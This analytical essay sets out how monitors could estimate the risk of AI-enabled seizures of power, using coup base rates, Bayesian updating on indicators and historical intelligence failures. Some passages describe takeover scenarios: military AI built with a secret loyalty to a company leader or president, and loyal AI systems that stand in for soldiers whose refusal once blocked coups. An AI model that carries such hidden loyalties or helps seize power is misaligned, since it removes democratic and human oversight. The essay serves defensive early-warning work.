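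It therefore makes sense to publish the indicators, the reasons for them and the evidence that would count against each one. Monitors should withhold the names of their sources and any details that are easy to exploit, such as the exact test questions and the dates of inspections. They could publish the questions after each inspection so that critics can judge whether the test was fair, and write new ones for the next inspection so that the published questions don't help anyone pass it.

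## How often power is seized, and what follows for AI

A suspicious contract or appointment is more alarming if power grabs are common in comparable countries and years. The best records cover coups. Powell and Thyne introduced a dataset of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and still update it. They count illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

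From 1950 to 2024 there were 491 coup attempts, and 245 of them succeeded. Adding up the years that each country existed in that period gives just over 12,000 country-years. In an average country and year, the chance of an attempt was therefore about 4.1% (491 / 12,000), and the chance of a successful coup was about 2.0%. There have been at least four more attempts since then. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* reports that soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025 and failed to do so in Benin. Powell and Thyne have tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026. They also expect to revise their data substantially soon, so these percentages are approximate.

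The number of coup attempts varies widely between countries. Noon Post reports a slightly different count, in which Africa accounts for 220 of 492 attempts. Bolivia has had 23 attempts. Venezuela has had 13, all of which failed.

The rate of successful coups also changes over time. Most successful coups since the Second World War happened from the 1960s through the 1980s, according to Pew Research Center's *Despite apparent coup in Zimbabwe, armed takeovers have become less common worldwide*. About one coup a year succeeded in the decade before 2021, compared with an average of over three a year since 1950. Then five succeeded in 2021. A forecast based on the long-run average would have been too high for 2015 and too low for 2021.

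### Rich democracies

Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, so the global average is a poor starting point for estimating the risk there. In the AXRP interview, Tom Davidson says that coups are very rare in robust democracies, but a clean record does not prove that the risk is zero. Suppose 30 rich democracies each went 50 years without a successful coup, for a total of 1,500 country-years. If the true rate were 0.2% a year, the chance of seeing no coups would still be about 5% (0.998^1,500). That record would be strong evidence against a rate of 2%, but not against 0.1%. At 0.1%, one of the 30 countries would have a successful coup about every 33 years on average.

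Rich democracies seem less secure against self-coups. In an article republished by Asia Times, the political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright count 46 attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, about a third of them in the decade to 2024. More than four in five attempts succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. If there were roughly 90 democracies throughout that decade, 15 attempts would be about 1.7% per democracy per year (15 / 900).

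At least two of the recent attempts were in rich democracies. Chin and Wright include Donald Trump's pressure on officials to overturn the 2020 US election result and President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law in South Korea in December 2024, both of which failed. If we count 35 countries as rich democracies, two attempts in ten years is a rate of about 0.6% per country per year (2 / 350). One attempt more or fewer would change this rate by half, but it is hard to argue that these countries are immune.

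The South Korean case also shows how a low base rate can lead forecasters to miss an attempt to seize power. Almost nobody in the country or abroad expected martial law, according to *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. In August 2024 an opposition lawmaker, Kim Min-seok, warned that it was imminent, but most people took this for partisan talk. A forecaster who knew only that South Korea was a consolidated democracy would probably have dismissed the warning too, and that judgment would have been right in most consolidated democracies in most years.

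In Chin and Wright's data, only a quarter of self-coup attempts in democracies involved an emergency declaration, so an indicator based on those declarations alone would have missed most of them. Over half of all attempts targeted the courts or the legislature, and around 40% aimed to undermine an election or keep the winner out of office.

### Slower democratic decline

Some leaders remove checks so gradually that no single act qualifies as a self-coup. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) tracks this using the institute's scores of how democratic countries are, which are based on experts' assessments. It identifies yearly falls of more than 0.01 in a country's electoral democracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, and classes the country as "autocratizing" if these falls add up to more than 0.1 within several years.

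By this measure, 44 countries were autocratizing in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. Of these 44, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of the 28 are now autocracies. This 54% breakdown rate is not annual, because the declines have lasted for different lengths of time. The final share could be higher, since Nord and colleagues identified eight of the 13 surviving democracies as autocratizers only this year or last.

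Counting new cases gives a better yearly rate. The 2026 report identifies ten new cases among 179 countries, or 5.6%. Over the past 25 years there have been 105 episodes, about four a year, or roughly 2.3% of countries annually.

The United States is one of the ten new cases. Nord and colleagues find that its score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, while elections remained largely unaffected. Since 1789, there have been only 35 larger one-year declines in any country's liberal democracy score. But a decline is not necessarily a power grab. Britain is also among the ten, largely because its score for freedom of expression and the media fell.

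### How the definition changes the rate

*Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2023) observes that researchers have many terms for leaders who expand their own power, but little agreement on what the terms cover. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu, 2024), for example, counts only "autocoups", in which leaders use unconstitutional means to stay in office beyond their legal term. It finds 83 attempts in democracies and autocracies from 1945 to 2023, of which 64 succeeded. This list would not include a president who shuts down the legislature but leaves office on time.

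At the other extreme, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois also includes conspiracies that never reached the stage of an attempt. The table compares the resulting rates, assuming 12,000 country-years each for Powell and Thyne's data and Zhu's, and 12,500 for the Cline Center's longer period.

| What the researchers count | Period | Cases | Yearly rate per country |
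|---|---|---|---|
| Autocoup attempts (Zhu) | 1945–2023 | 83 | 0.7% |
| Self-coup attempts by elected leaders (Chin and Wright) | Decade to 2024 | About 15 | 1.7% of democracies |
| Successful coups (Powell and Thyne) | 1950–2024 | 245 | 2.0% |
| Successful coups (Cline Center) | 1945–early 2026 | 472 | 3.8% |
| All coup attempts (Powell and Thyne) | 1950–2024 | 491 | 4.1% |
| New cases of democratic decline (Nord and colleagues) | 2025 | 10 | 5.6% |
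| Coups, failed attempts and conspiracies (Cline Center) | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 9.3% |

The highest rate is about 13 times the lowest. The Cline Center counts nearly twice as many successful coups as Powell and Thyne do, even though successful coups should be the easiest to recognise.

These lists are also less independent than they look. Two recent revisions added 161 events to the Cline Center's data, including 66 that Powell and Thyne had considered and rejected and another 47 from the dataset that Chin and Wright work on. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015) describes adding cases to its own list after comparing it with Powell and Thyne's. Several datasets may therefore agree on an event only because their compilers read each other's work.

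Conspiracies are in some ways the most relevant category for early warning, because a warning should come before an attempt. But researchers can count only the 281 conspiracies that were discovered. Plots that were quietly abandoned are missing, so 9.3% is probably too low.

### What statistical forecasts have achieved

A base rate assigns the same risk to every country in a group. Statistical forecasters try to identify which countries are at higher risk, but Zhu notes that scholars have proposed nearly a hundred variables to explain coups without agreeing on a baseline model.

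One of the best-known models is much simpler. Jack Goldstone and colleagues published it in 2010 for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. It has four inputs: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities. With a two-year lead time, it was over 80% accurate at distinguishing countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable. Instability here included civil wars as well as democratic reversals.

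Despite that figure, most of the warnings could be false in practice. The researchers compared unstable countries with a sample of stable ones, but a monitor has to cover every country, and nearly all of them are stable. Suppose analysts apply a model like this to 160 countries, four of which are about to become unstable, and it classifies 80% of each group correctly. On average, it would flag about three of the four and 31 of the other 156, so about nine in ten flagged countries would have no event.

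CoupCast, a project of the One Earth Future Foundation, made monthly forecasts of coup risk from data such as regime type, the leader's time in office and election timing. Since 1950, the average risk has been about 0.3% per country per month. Anyone who always predicted "no coup" would be right more than 99% of the time, so overall accuracy is a useless measure of skill for monthly forecasts. Even a country with ten times the average risk would have no coup attempt in about 97 months out of 100.

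We can run a small test of V-Dem's watchlist of countries close to qualifying as autocratizers by comparing it with later events. Of the ten new cases in the 2026 report, Madagascar, Slovakia, Slovenia and Togo had been on the previous year's list, Croatia and Italy had been "near misses", and Cambodia, Kuwait, Britain and the United States had been neither. The list therefore identified 40% of the new cases, or 60% counting the near misses, but these figures don't account for listed countries that stayed stable. The American case was hard to predict because a list of countries already in decline gives little warning of a sudden fall.

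V-Dem's thresholds also delay recognition. The decline began after 2012 in Croatia, 2015 in Cambodia and 2020 in Britain, yet all three appeared as new cases only in the 2026 report. Nord and colleagues set the thresholds high to avoid false positives, which is sensible for historians of democracy but shortens a warning system's lead time by years.

Other recent work explains coups after they have happened. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026) traced the 2025 events in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin to root causes, more immediate political dynamics and triggers, drawing on research for a data-driven tool called Africa Transition Insights. Separating causes this way may help analysts decide what to monitor, but explaining three known crises is much easier than identifying them in advance.

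None of these methods was designed to detect the use of AI. The United States has low infant mortality and peaceful neighbours, so Goldstone's model would give it a low risk on those inputs even if its army had just bought robots that obeyed only the president. Such models can give a starting estimate of a country's risk, but the twelve indicators would have to account for the risk added by AI.

### Which history to compare with AI

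An analyst also has to decide which past events an AI-enabled power grab resembles (the reference-class problem), and this choice largely determines the starting estimate. The estimate is about 4% a year if the comparison is an attempted ordinary coup in an average country, 1.7% if it is a self-coup in a democracy, and probably below 0.2% if it is a successful coup in a rich democracy.

Companies are harder to classify. Millions have existed and hardly any have taken over a government, which suggests a rate close to zero. But the English and Dutch East India companies, which had armies and trading monopolies, came to rule large territories. An AI company has no army, though it might supply one. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that almost all the experts agreed that AI labs are already gaining power relative to the public sector.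 Still, Hadshar points out that no company earns even 1% of global GDP, which is a reason for caution about comparing AI companies to the East India companies.

Technological monopolies provide even less evidence. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to take over the world. This is mildly reassuring, but one case lasting four years is not enough to calculate a useful rate.

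No group has ever gained control of the whole world. One standard way to estimate the probability of an event without past cases is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives (s + 1) / (n + 2) for an event that has happened s times in n trials. If we treat each year since 1945 as a trial, 80 years without a global takeover give 1 / 82, or 1.2% a year. Starting with the first states, about 5,000 years ago, gives 0.02% a year, which is lower by a factor of about 60 only because the starting date is different.

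#### The case for relying on history

Detailed stories about AI coups are easy to believe, and people who tell them may forget how many things can go wrong. A base rate accounts for these problems because it includes real plots that failed through nervous officers, leaks or bad luck. Davidson himself describes some obstacles that an AI company's leader might face. Military equipment would probably run on hundreds of specialised AI systems, so a general-purpose model with a secret loyalty would not automatically control any of them. It would have to build that loyalty into weapons while contractors and the armed forces checked the designs, which Davidson thinks might be too difficult.

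*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* covers more than 2,000 regimes from 1789 to 2016, a period that included the spread of railways, radio and computers. Overall, the regimes most often ended through coups or through changes that the rulers themselves guided, and the frequency of breakdowns rose and fell in cycles. Anyone who thinks AI will break this pattern should explain why those earlier technologies did not.

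#### The case against relying on history

The reply is that AI could replace the people whose cooperation made coups difficult. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore mainly need to persuade the army that the coup has already succeeded, which is why many capture a radio station early on. Persuading the army would be very hard in the United States, because soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution.

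Military AI would have no such expectations unless somebody built them in. Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed with only 10% of the systems loyal to the plotters if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He also mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because too many parts of society were dissatisfied with it. A ruler who could replace those people with automated systems might not have to give up power. On this view, the low rate of coups in rich democracies is evidence that a safeguard worked in the past, but we can infer little from it about what would happen without that safeguard.

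#### Combining the two

The second argument is convincing about the mechanism, but it includes no estimate of the size of the effect. One way to use both arguments is to split the historical rate into parts and change only those that AI would affect. Attempted self-coups in rich democracies occur at a rough rate of 0.6% a year. If loyal AI made these attempts succeed as often as self-coups do elsewhere, about four times in five, the rate of successful self-coups would be roughly 0.5% a year, or 9% over 20 years.

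Leaders might also try to seize power more often. In an online version of *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, Zhu finds that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether people attempt a coup. If attempts doubled as well, the risk over 20 years would be about 17%. These inputs are guesses based on two events, so the results are only illustrative. But sceptics can identify which number they dispute, and evidence about military AI would directly inform the estimate of the success rate.

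### Turning an estimate into a yearly rate

Experts usually estimate the total risk from AI, while the historical rates are yearly. To compare them, we need a period and an assumption about how the risk is distributed over it. If the total probability is P, the period is T years and the risk is the same every year, the yearly rate r is:

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

nonplus gives a 23% chance of fewer than 25 people controlling humanity's future. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is a risk of 1 − 0.77^(1/20), or about 1.3% a year. Dividing 23% by 20 gives 1.15%, which is slightly too low because each year's risk applies only if the takeover has not already happened.

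The 20-year deadline is an added assumption, not part of the estimate. The estimate itself assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem. The table shows how much these choices matter.

| Assumption | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 23%, spread evenly over 50 years | 0.5% |
| A 50% chance that both conditions hold, so 11.5% over 20 years | 0.6%, plus any risk if they fail |
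| 23%, spread evenly over 20 years | 1.3% |
| No risk for ten years, then 23% over the next ten | 0%, then 2.6% |
| 23%, all within five years | 5.1% |

The least plausible assumption is that the risk is spread evenly over time. If the danger depends on AI replacing soldiers and officials, it should be low until that becomes possible and then rise sharply. A monitor that used 1.3% throughout would overestimate the risk at first and underestimate it later.

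A survey of 272 AI experts needs fewer added assumptions because it specifies a period. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey asked about the next five years, and power centralisation was among the five risks with the most severe expected harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from power centralisation above 10%, even if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. A 10% chance over five years is equivalent to about 2.1% a year.

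There are two reasons to be cautious about this number. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe on current trends. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9^18). The risks overlap, so the experts' answers don't imply a chance that high, but they may have set their probabilities too high or used the word "catastrophic" too loosely. Power centralisation could also do great harm without anyone seizing power illegally.

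When asked for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10% but called the number "very made up". He reasoned that a coup might require a couple of unlikely steps, each with a probability of around 40%, although two such steps would give 16%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because either company leaders or the government could carry out a coup. He did not specify a period, but 10% over 20 years would be about 0.5% a year.

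These yearly rates are not all comparable, because Davidson's is for one country and nonplus's is for the whole world. The 4.1% rate for coup attempts is also per country, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.3% rate for a global takeover. Worldwide, there have been six or seven coup attempts in an average year since 1950.

The same distinction matters when analysts suspect a particular person. If the global risk is 1.3% this year and ten groups could plausibly seize control, the average risk for each is 0.13% before considering any specific evidence. A president with a loyal army and an allied AI company should get a higher estimate than that, but the analyst must then lower the estimates for the other groups or raise the total.

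## How much one sighting should change the estimate

Historical rates give a monitor a starting estimate, and Bayes' rule shows how far to move it when an indicator appears. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1%, for example, is odds of 1 to 99. The rule is:

odds after the sighting = odds before the sighting × likelihood ratio

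The likelihood ratio is the probability of the sighting if someone is preparing a power grab, divided by its probability if nobody is. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, which describes the CIA's research on the theorem, gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If the move is twice as likely before a war as at other times, the ratio is 2, and seeing the move doubles the odds of war. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

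### A worked example

Suppose 1% of comparable cases are real plots, and an indicator appears in 80% of real plots and 8% of innocent cases. The likelihood ratio is 10 (80 / 8), so one sighting raises the odds of a real plot from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%.

In whole numbers, the same calculation starts with 1,000 cases, of which 10 are plots and 990 are innocent. The indicator appears in 8 of the plots and about 79 of the innocent cases. An analyst who sees the indicator is therefore looking at one of about 87 cases, only 8 of which are plots.

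Many people would guess something closer to 80%. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) describes an almost identical problem about breast cancer screening, where the right answer is just under 8%. In an earlier study, 95 of 100 physicians gave answers roughly ten times too high. One likely reason is that people confuse the share of plotters who show the sign, which is high, with the share of people showing the sign who are plotters.

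Mandel taught 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school to draw such problems as trees of whole numbers. Their probabilities for two rival explanations, which should have added up to 100%, added up to 91% on average before the lesson and 99% after it. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) found in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* that whole numbers also help when there are several clues. But Mandel tested the trainees immediately after the lesson, and every problem gave both explanations an equal chance at the start. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the lesson would stop analysts from overreacting when the starting probability is 1%.

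A sign that is almost certain to appear during a real plot is still weak evidence if it is also likely to appear without one. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* (Schweitzer) describes an Israeli minister's remark that the economy was one of war and scarcity. An analyst might expect such a remark with 99% probability if Israel were planning an attack and 80% probability if it were not, so hearing it would raise a 10% estimate only to 12%. Military contracts are probably similarly weak evidence that an AI company is assisting a power grab. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports close military ties at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. If nearly every leading developer has such ties, they can't help an analyst work out which one is assisting a power grab.

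The worked example also assumes that the indicator really occurred. Suppose the analyst has only the word of an informant, who reports the indicator in 90% of cases where it occurred and falsely reports it in 10% of cases where it did not occur. A report would then arrive in 74% of plots and about 16% of innocent cases. The likelihood ratio falls to 4.5, and the probability rises only to about 4%.

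Zlotnick warns that analysts' opinions of a source depend on what they already believe. In 1962, an analyst who thought it foolish for the Soviet Union to send missiles to Cuba might have doubted Cuban refugees who described them. An analyst who starts with a low estimate of the chance of a plot, and then dismisses reports of one because it is unlikely, counts the low estimate twice.

### A second indicator

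Now suppose we see a second indicator, which also occurs in 80% of plots and 8% of innocent cases. How much it should change the estimate depends on whether it is independent of the first. The two are independent if, among plots, the second is equally common whether or not the first is present, and the same is true among innocent cases.

| | All cases | First indicator appears | Both appear, if independent | Both appear, if the second repeats the first |
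|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real plots | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Innocent cases | 990 | 79 | 6.3 | 79 |
| Probability of a plot | 1% | 9% | 50% | 9% |

If the indicators are independent, the analyst can multiply the odds by 10 again, and the probability reaches about 50%. If the second indicator only repeats the first, it adds nothing. Most pairs of indicators fall in between. For example, if the second sign appears in 80% of the real cases that have the first sign and 40% of the innocent ones, the second sighting has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the probability rises to about 17%.

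The simplest kind of repetition is two reports of one event. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. Online, the same article can appear on different sites. DiMolfetta's article for Nextgov on the June 2026 order, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026), also ran on Defense One under a nearly identical headline, so a monitor that counted headlines would have recorded two indications.

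*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect and cites several experiments in which people made it. The CIA's analysts had simple rules to avoid it. Schweitzer's team asked participants to rate only one of any group of overlapping items. An earlier project merged duplicates into one list. For example, if one analyst had listed a Soviet diplomatic probe and another had listed a contact between Soviet and American officials, the list would have included them as a single event.

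### When one decision causes several signs

Different events can also share a cause, which is harder to notice. The June order, for example, led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models. By July, the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials and AI companies were working on secret safety measures while the companies pitched ideas to keep their federal contracts.

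Restricted access, secrecy and government contracts could all follow from a single judgement that the newest models threaten national security, so a monitor that sees all three may not have three separate indications. Officials who believe the models are a threat have reasons to limit who can use them, classify the details and work more closely with the developers.

Suppose each of the three signs appears in 80% of plots and 8% of innocent cases. If the signs are independent, seeing all three multiplies the odds of a plot by 1,000 and raises its probability to 91%. Now suppose one security decision produces all three signs in 20 of the 990 innocent cases, or about 2%. About five of the ten plots would also show all three, so the probability of a plot would be only about 20%.

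*Phantom Evidence* (2026), which is about false positives in science, gives a formula for a related case. If n measurements of the same thing all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If measurements have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, three of them give as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred give as much as slightly less than two. Indicators are not measurements of this kind, so this calculation is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that a monitor should look for a sign with a different cause before collecting more signs with the same cause.

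Finding an innocent cause that could explain several warning signs can sharply reduce suspicion. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of Sam, an Olympic swimmer who takes a drug test. In the example, about 1% of swimmers cheat. A positive first sample raises the probability that Sam cheated to 32%, and a positive second sample raises it to 96%. Then her doctor confirms that she was taking a permitted medicine that can trigger the test. The probability falls to 49%, because the medicine could have affected both samples.

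A security order could also provide an innocent explanation for a president's suspicious actions, unless the order is a pretext. If plotters issue such orders more often than innocent leaders do, the order is itself evidence of a plot. The analyst should then count the order once and ignore any signs that would follow from it whether or not the president is plotting.

Zlotnick describes a related problem that arises late in a crisis. A big power has threatened its small neighbour for weeks, and now its troops move towards the border. By then, the only believable innocent explanation is that the big power is applying extreme pressure without intending to invade. Troop movements are about as likely under that explanation as before an invasion, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the analyst barely changes the estimate. The analyst can reason correctly at every step and still be surprised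 by the invasion.

Secrecy around AI can have an innocent explanation, such as a genuine security clampdown. Once a clampdown is clearly under way, further secrecy should change the estimate only slightly. An analyst would learn more from signs that a clampdown does not require, such as AI systems that obey the president after a court has ruled against her.

### When an expected sign does not appear

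If seeing an indicator raises the estimate, not seeing it must lower the estimate. In the worked example, the indicator is absent in 2 of the 10 plots and about 911 of the 990 innocent cases, so its absence lowers the probability of a plot from 1% to about 0.2%. An analyst who raises the estimate after every sighting but never lowers it will grow more and more suspicious even if nobody is planning anything.

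Not seeing a sign should lower the estimate less when observers were unlikely to see it even if it was there. Suppose a clause appears in 80% of plotters' contracts and 8% of innocent ones, but the contracts are secret and only one in ten leaks. Observers would then see the clause in 8% of plots and 0.8% of innocent cases. Seeing the clause still has a likelihood ratio of 10. Not seeing it would have a ratio of 0.22 if every contract were public, but here the ratio is 0.93 (92 / 99.2), so a 1% estimate falls only to 0.93%.

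It therefore makes sense to record two likelihood ratios for each indicator, one for its presence and one for its absence. Shiller and colleagues do this in their model of the evidence for consciousness in AI systems and animals. In one of their categories, for features that non-conscious systems very rarely have, finding the feature multiplies the odds of consciousness by 16.5, and confirming its absence multiplies them by 0.69.

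The absence of an event is easy to overlook because people seldom report that nothing changed. Schweitzer's team sometimes dealt with this by adding an item to the list for how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that only the listed events would occur and be seen. Anyone monitoring concentration of power could make the same estimate every quarter.

Reassuring evidence also loses value over time. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick points out that even an analyst who believed them should not have treated the statement as a permanent commitment, because governments change their minds. Similarly, a clean audit in January is weak evidence about a model that the company retrains in June. To account for ageing evidence, Schweitzer's team dropped old items and recalculated from a fixed recent period.

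### Ways to combine many indicators

The simplest method is to count the indicators that have appeared. This works only if the indicators are independent and equally diagnostic, and if the analyst also accounts for those that have not appeared. Five independent indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, together multiply the odds by about 2.5. One indicator with a ratio of 10 is much stronger evidence, but counting would rank it below the five.

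A weighted score can correct for differences in strength between indicators. If each weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio and the indicators are independent, adding the weights gives the same result as Bayes' rule, but designers usually choose weights in other ways. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, by Snell, Mohamed and colleagues, presents a pilot index of 27 countries' vulnerability, built from 117 indicators in five groups. New Zealand ranks tenth on the ordinary average of the five group scores, but nineteenth on a geometric average, which penalises a single low score more heavily. The ordinary average assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, which is doubtful if someone seizing power needs only one weak point.

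A Bayesian network can represent shared causes directly. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. Software then uses each new fact to update the other probabilities. Nicholson and colleagues report two experiments with BARD, a program that helps beginners build such networks. In the first, 29 people working alone with BARD wrote substantially better answers to reasoning problems than 30 people with general training and office software. In the second, groups using BARD outperformed individuals using other tools, but the benefit could have come from the software or from working in a group. The problems suited the method and gave enough information for markers to score the answers. The experiments didn't test whether people can draw the right network for a situation nobody has seen before.

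Drawing the arrows also helps analysts distinguish symptoms from causes. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba. He meant to deter the Soviet leaders, so any effect his warnings had should have lowered the estimated chance that missiles were coming. Zlotnick imagines a careless analyst who raises the estimate instead, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if missiles were coming. Similarly, legislators may be more likely to pass a law requiring military AI to refuse unlawful orders when they fear a coup, but the law also makes a coup harder.

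The remaining method is structured expert judgement, such as the Delphi process, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Schweitzer cites a 1937 study in which 220 people who knew about world affairs estimated the chance of war between 88 pairs of states. Their answers correlated highly with the sides states took in the Second World War and the order in which they entered it. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one war.

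*The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, by Fisk, describes a CIA test that combined expert judgement with Bayes' rule. Six analysts estimated the chance of a Soviet attack on China during September 1969, with starting estimates from 20% to 85%. Each week they gave a new overall estimate and also judged how likely the week's events were with and without a coming attack. One such event was that the Soviet army had called up no reservists. For five of the six, Bayes' rule gave a lower probability throughout than their own overall estimates. No attack came, so the lower figures were more accurate, but any method that lowered the estimates would also have improved accuracy in this case.

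Schweitzer's later reports on possible wars in Asia and the Middle East had the same limitation, because they correctly predicted only that no war would break out. The calculated probabilities also moved away from 50% faster than the analysts' intuitive estimates did. Schweitzer counts this as an advantage, but it could result from double counting evidence.

Fisk's strongest evidence is for the more modest benefit of showing where analysts disagree. Before the test, analysts accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. Afterwards, the record showed that one analyst considered the Soviet premier's visit to Beijing irrelevant, while another saw it as a strong sign against war. People who disagree about an AI company could use such a record to find out whether they disagree about the facts, what the facts mean or the starting estimate.

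None of these methods deserves trust just because it looks rigorous. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* disputes the common assumption that an imperfect structured technique is better than none. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* found that analysts may do better with hypotheses in the rows of a table and evidence in the columns, the reverse of the standard layout for analysis of competing hypotheses.

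For twelve indicators with several likely shared causes, a small network with probabilities from a Delphi panel seems most sensible, mainly because people have to write down the shared causes to build it, which they could ignore with a count or a score.

### Using ranges

The 80% and 8% in the worked example are invented, and nobody can measure the 80%, because there are no known AI-enabled power grabs to study. Analysts can instead give a range for each number and calculate the lowest and highest results. Suppose they think the indicator would appear in 50% to 90% of plots and in 3% to 20% of innocent cases. The likelihood ratio is then between 2.5 (50 / 20) and 30 (90 / 3), and a 1% estimate rises to between 2% and 23%.

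The starting estimate matters as much as the ratio. The table shows the probability of a plot after one sighting.

| Starting probability | Likelihood ratio of 3 | Likelihood ratio of 10 | Likelihood ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 61% |

More indicators can widen the range. Two independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio between 3 and 30, raise a 1% estimate to anywhere from 8% to 90%. Reporting a single number from that range would be misleading. Whether the result justifies action depends on the costs of false alarms and misses. The range for the starting estimate should also exclude zero because, as Schweitzer notes, no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

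However, the extreme values of the two rates may not occur together. *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* (2014) shows how to calculate upper and lower limits for the weight of evidence, and distinguishes cases where the uncertain numbers vary independently from cases where they are linked. For example, a strict definition of a suspicious clause might match 50% of plots and 3% of innocent cases, while a loose one matches 90% and 20%. The likelihood ratio is about 17 for the strict definition and 4.5 for the loose one, so the probability is between 4% and 14%, compared with 2% to 23% if the two rates varied independently.

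Analysts can also narrow the range by measuring how often the sign appears in innocent cases. If they read a random sample of 200 ordinary government AI contracts and find the clause in 16, the true rate is probably between 5% and 13%. Even if the rate among plots could still be anywhere from 50% to 90%, the estimate after one sighting would now be between 4% and 15%. A few of the sampled contracts might belong to plotters, but if plots are rare, this hardly affects the measured rate. Collecting ordinary contracts may improve the estimate more than writing another scenario about how a coup might happen.

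Shiller and colleagues face a similar problem, because nobody can directly check which systems are conscious. They turn verbal judgements into likelihood ratios, from 1.5 for weak support to 50 for overwhelming support, and adjust these for how common a feature is in non-conscious systems. Their final probabilities depend heavily on the starting estimate, so they place more trust in the direction of the change and the ranking of the systems, which mostly stayed the same when they varied that estimate. A power monitor could likewise report that the evidence against a company has strengthened since last year, even if it can't defend an exact probability.

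They also checked the model on cases with uncontroversial answers. Starting from a one-in-six probability of consciousness, it gave 85% for humans and 0.6% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Analysts could test the entries that don't depend on AI, such as an oversight body losing its powers, on past self-coups and on quiet years in the same countries. If the ratios made the quiet years look more suspicious than the self-coups, analysts would need to revise them.

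## What went wrong at Pearl Harbor and in the Yom Kippur War

Bayes' rule helps only if the evidence reaches someone willing to change their mind. On 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, in Hawaii. On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Before each attack, the defenders had seen many of the signs that a list of war indicators would include, but the attack still surprised them. Official inquiries later questioned many of the people involved, so we can trace who knew what, when, and how they interpreted it.

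### What American officials knew in 1941

In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy wrote in a letter that a war with Japan could easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor. He ranked bombers and torpedo planes as the greatest dangers, ahead of sabotage, and thought the existing defences were satisfactory against everything except those two. Copies of the letter went to both main commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel of the Pacific Fleet and General Walter Short of the Army. The report of the first presidential commission on the attack, printed by the U.S. Senate (1942), quotes the letter.

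American codebreakers were also reading Japan's diplomatic messages, under the code name Magic. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a digest of a congressional investigation prepared by the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, reports that few people saw them. The Army did not forward any of the messages to Hawaii because it didn't trust its own codes. The Navy sent Kimmel occasional paraphrases. Even the general who ran the Army's intelligence branch had no access. Congress concluded that officials had valued keeping the codebreaking secret more than the information it produced.

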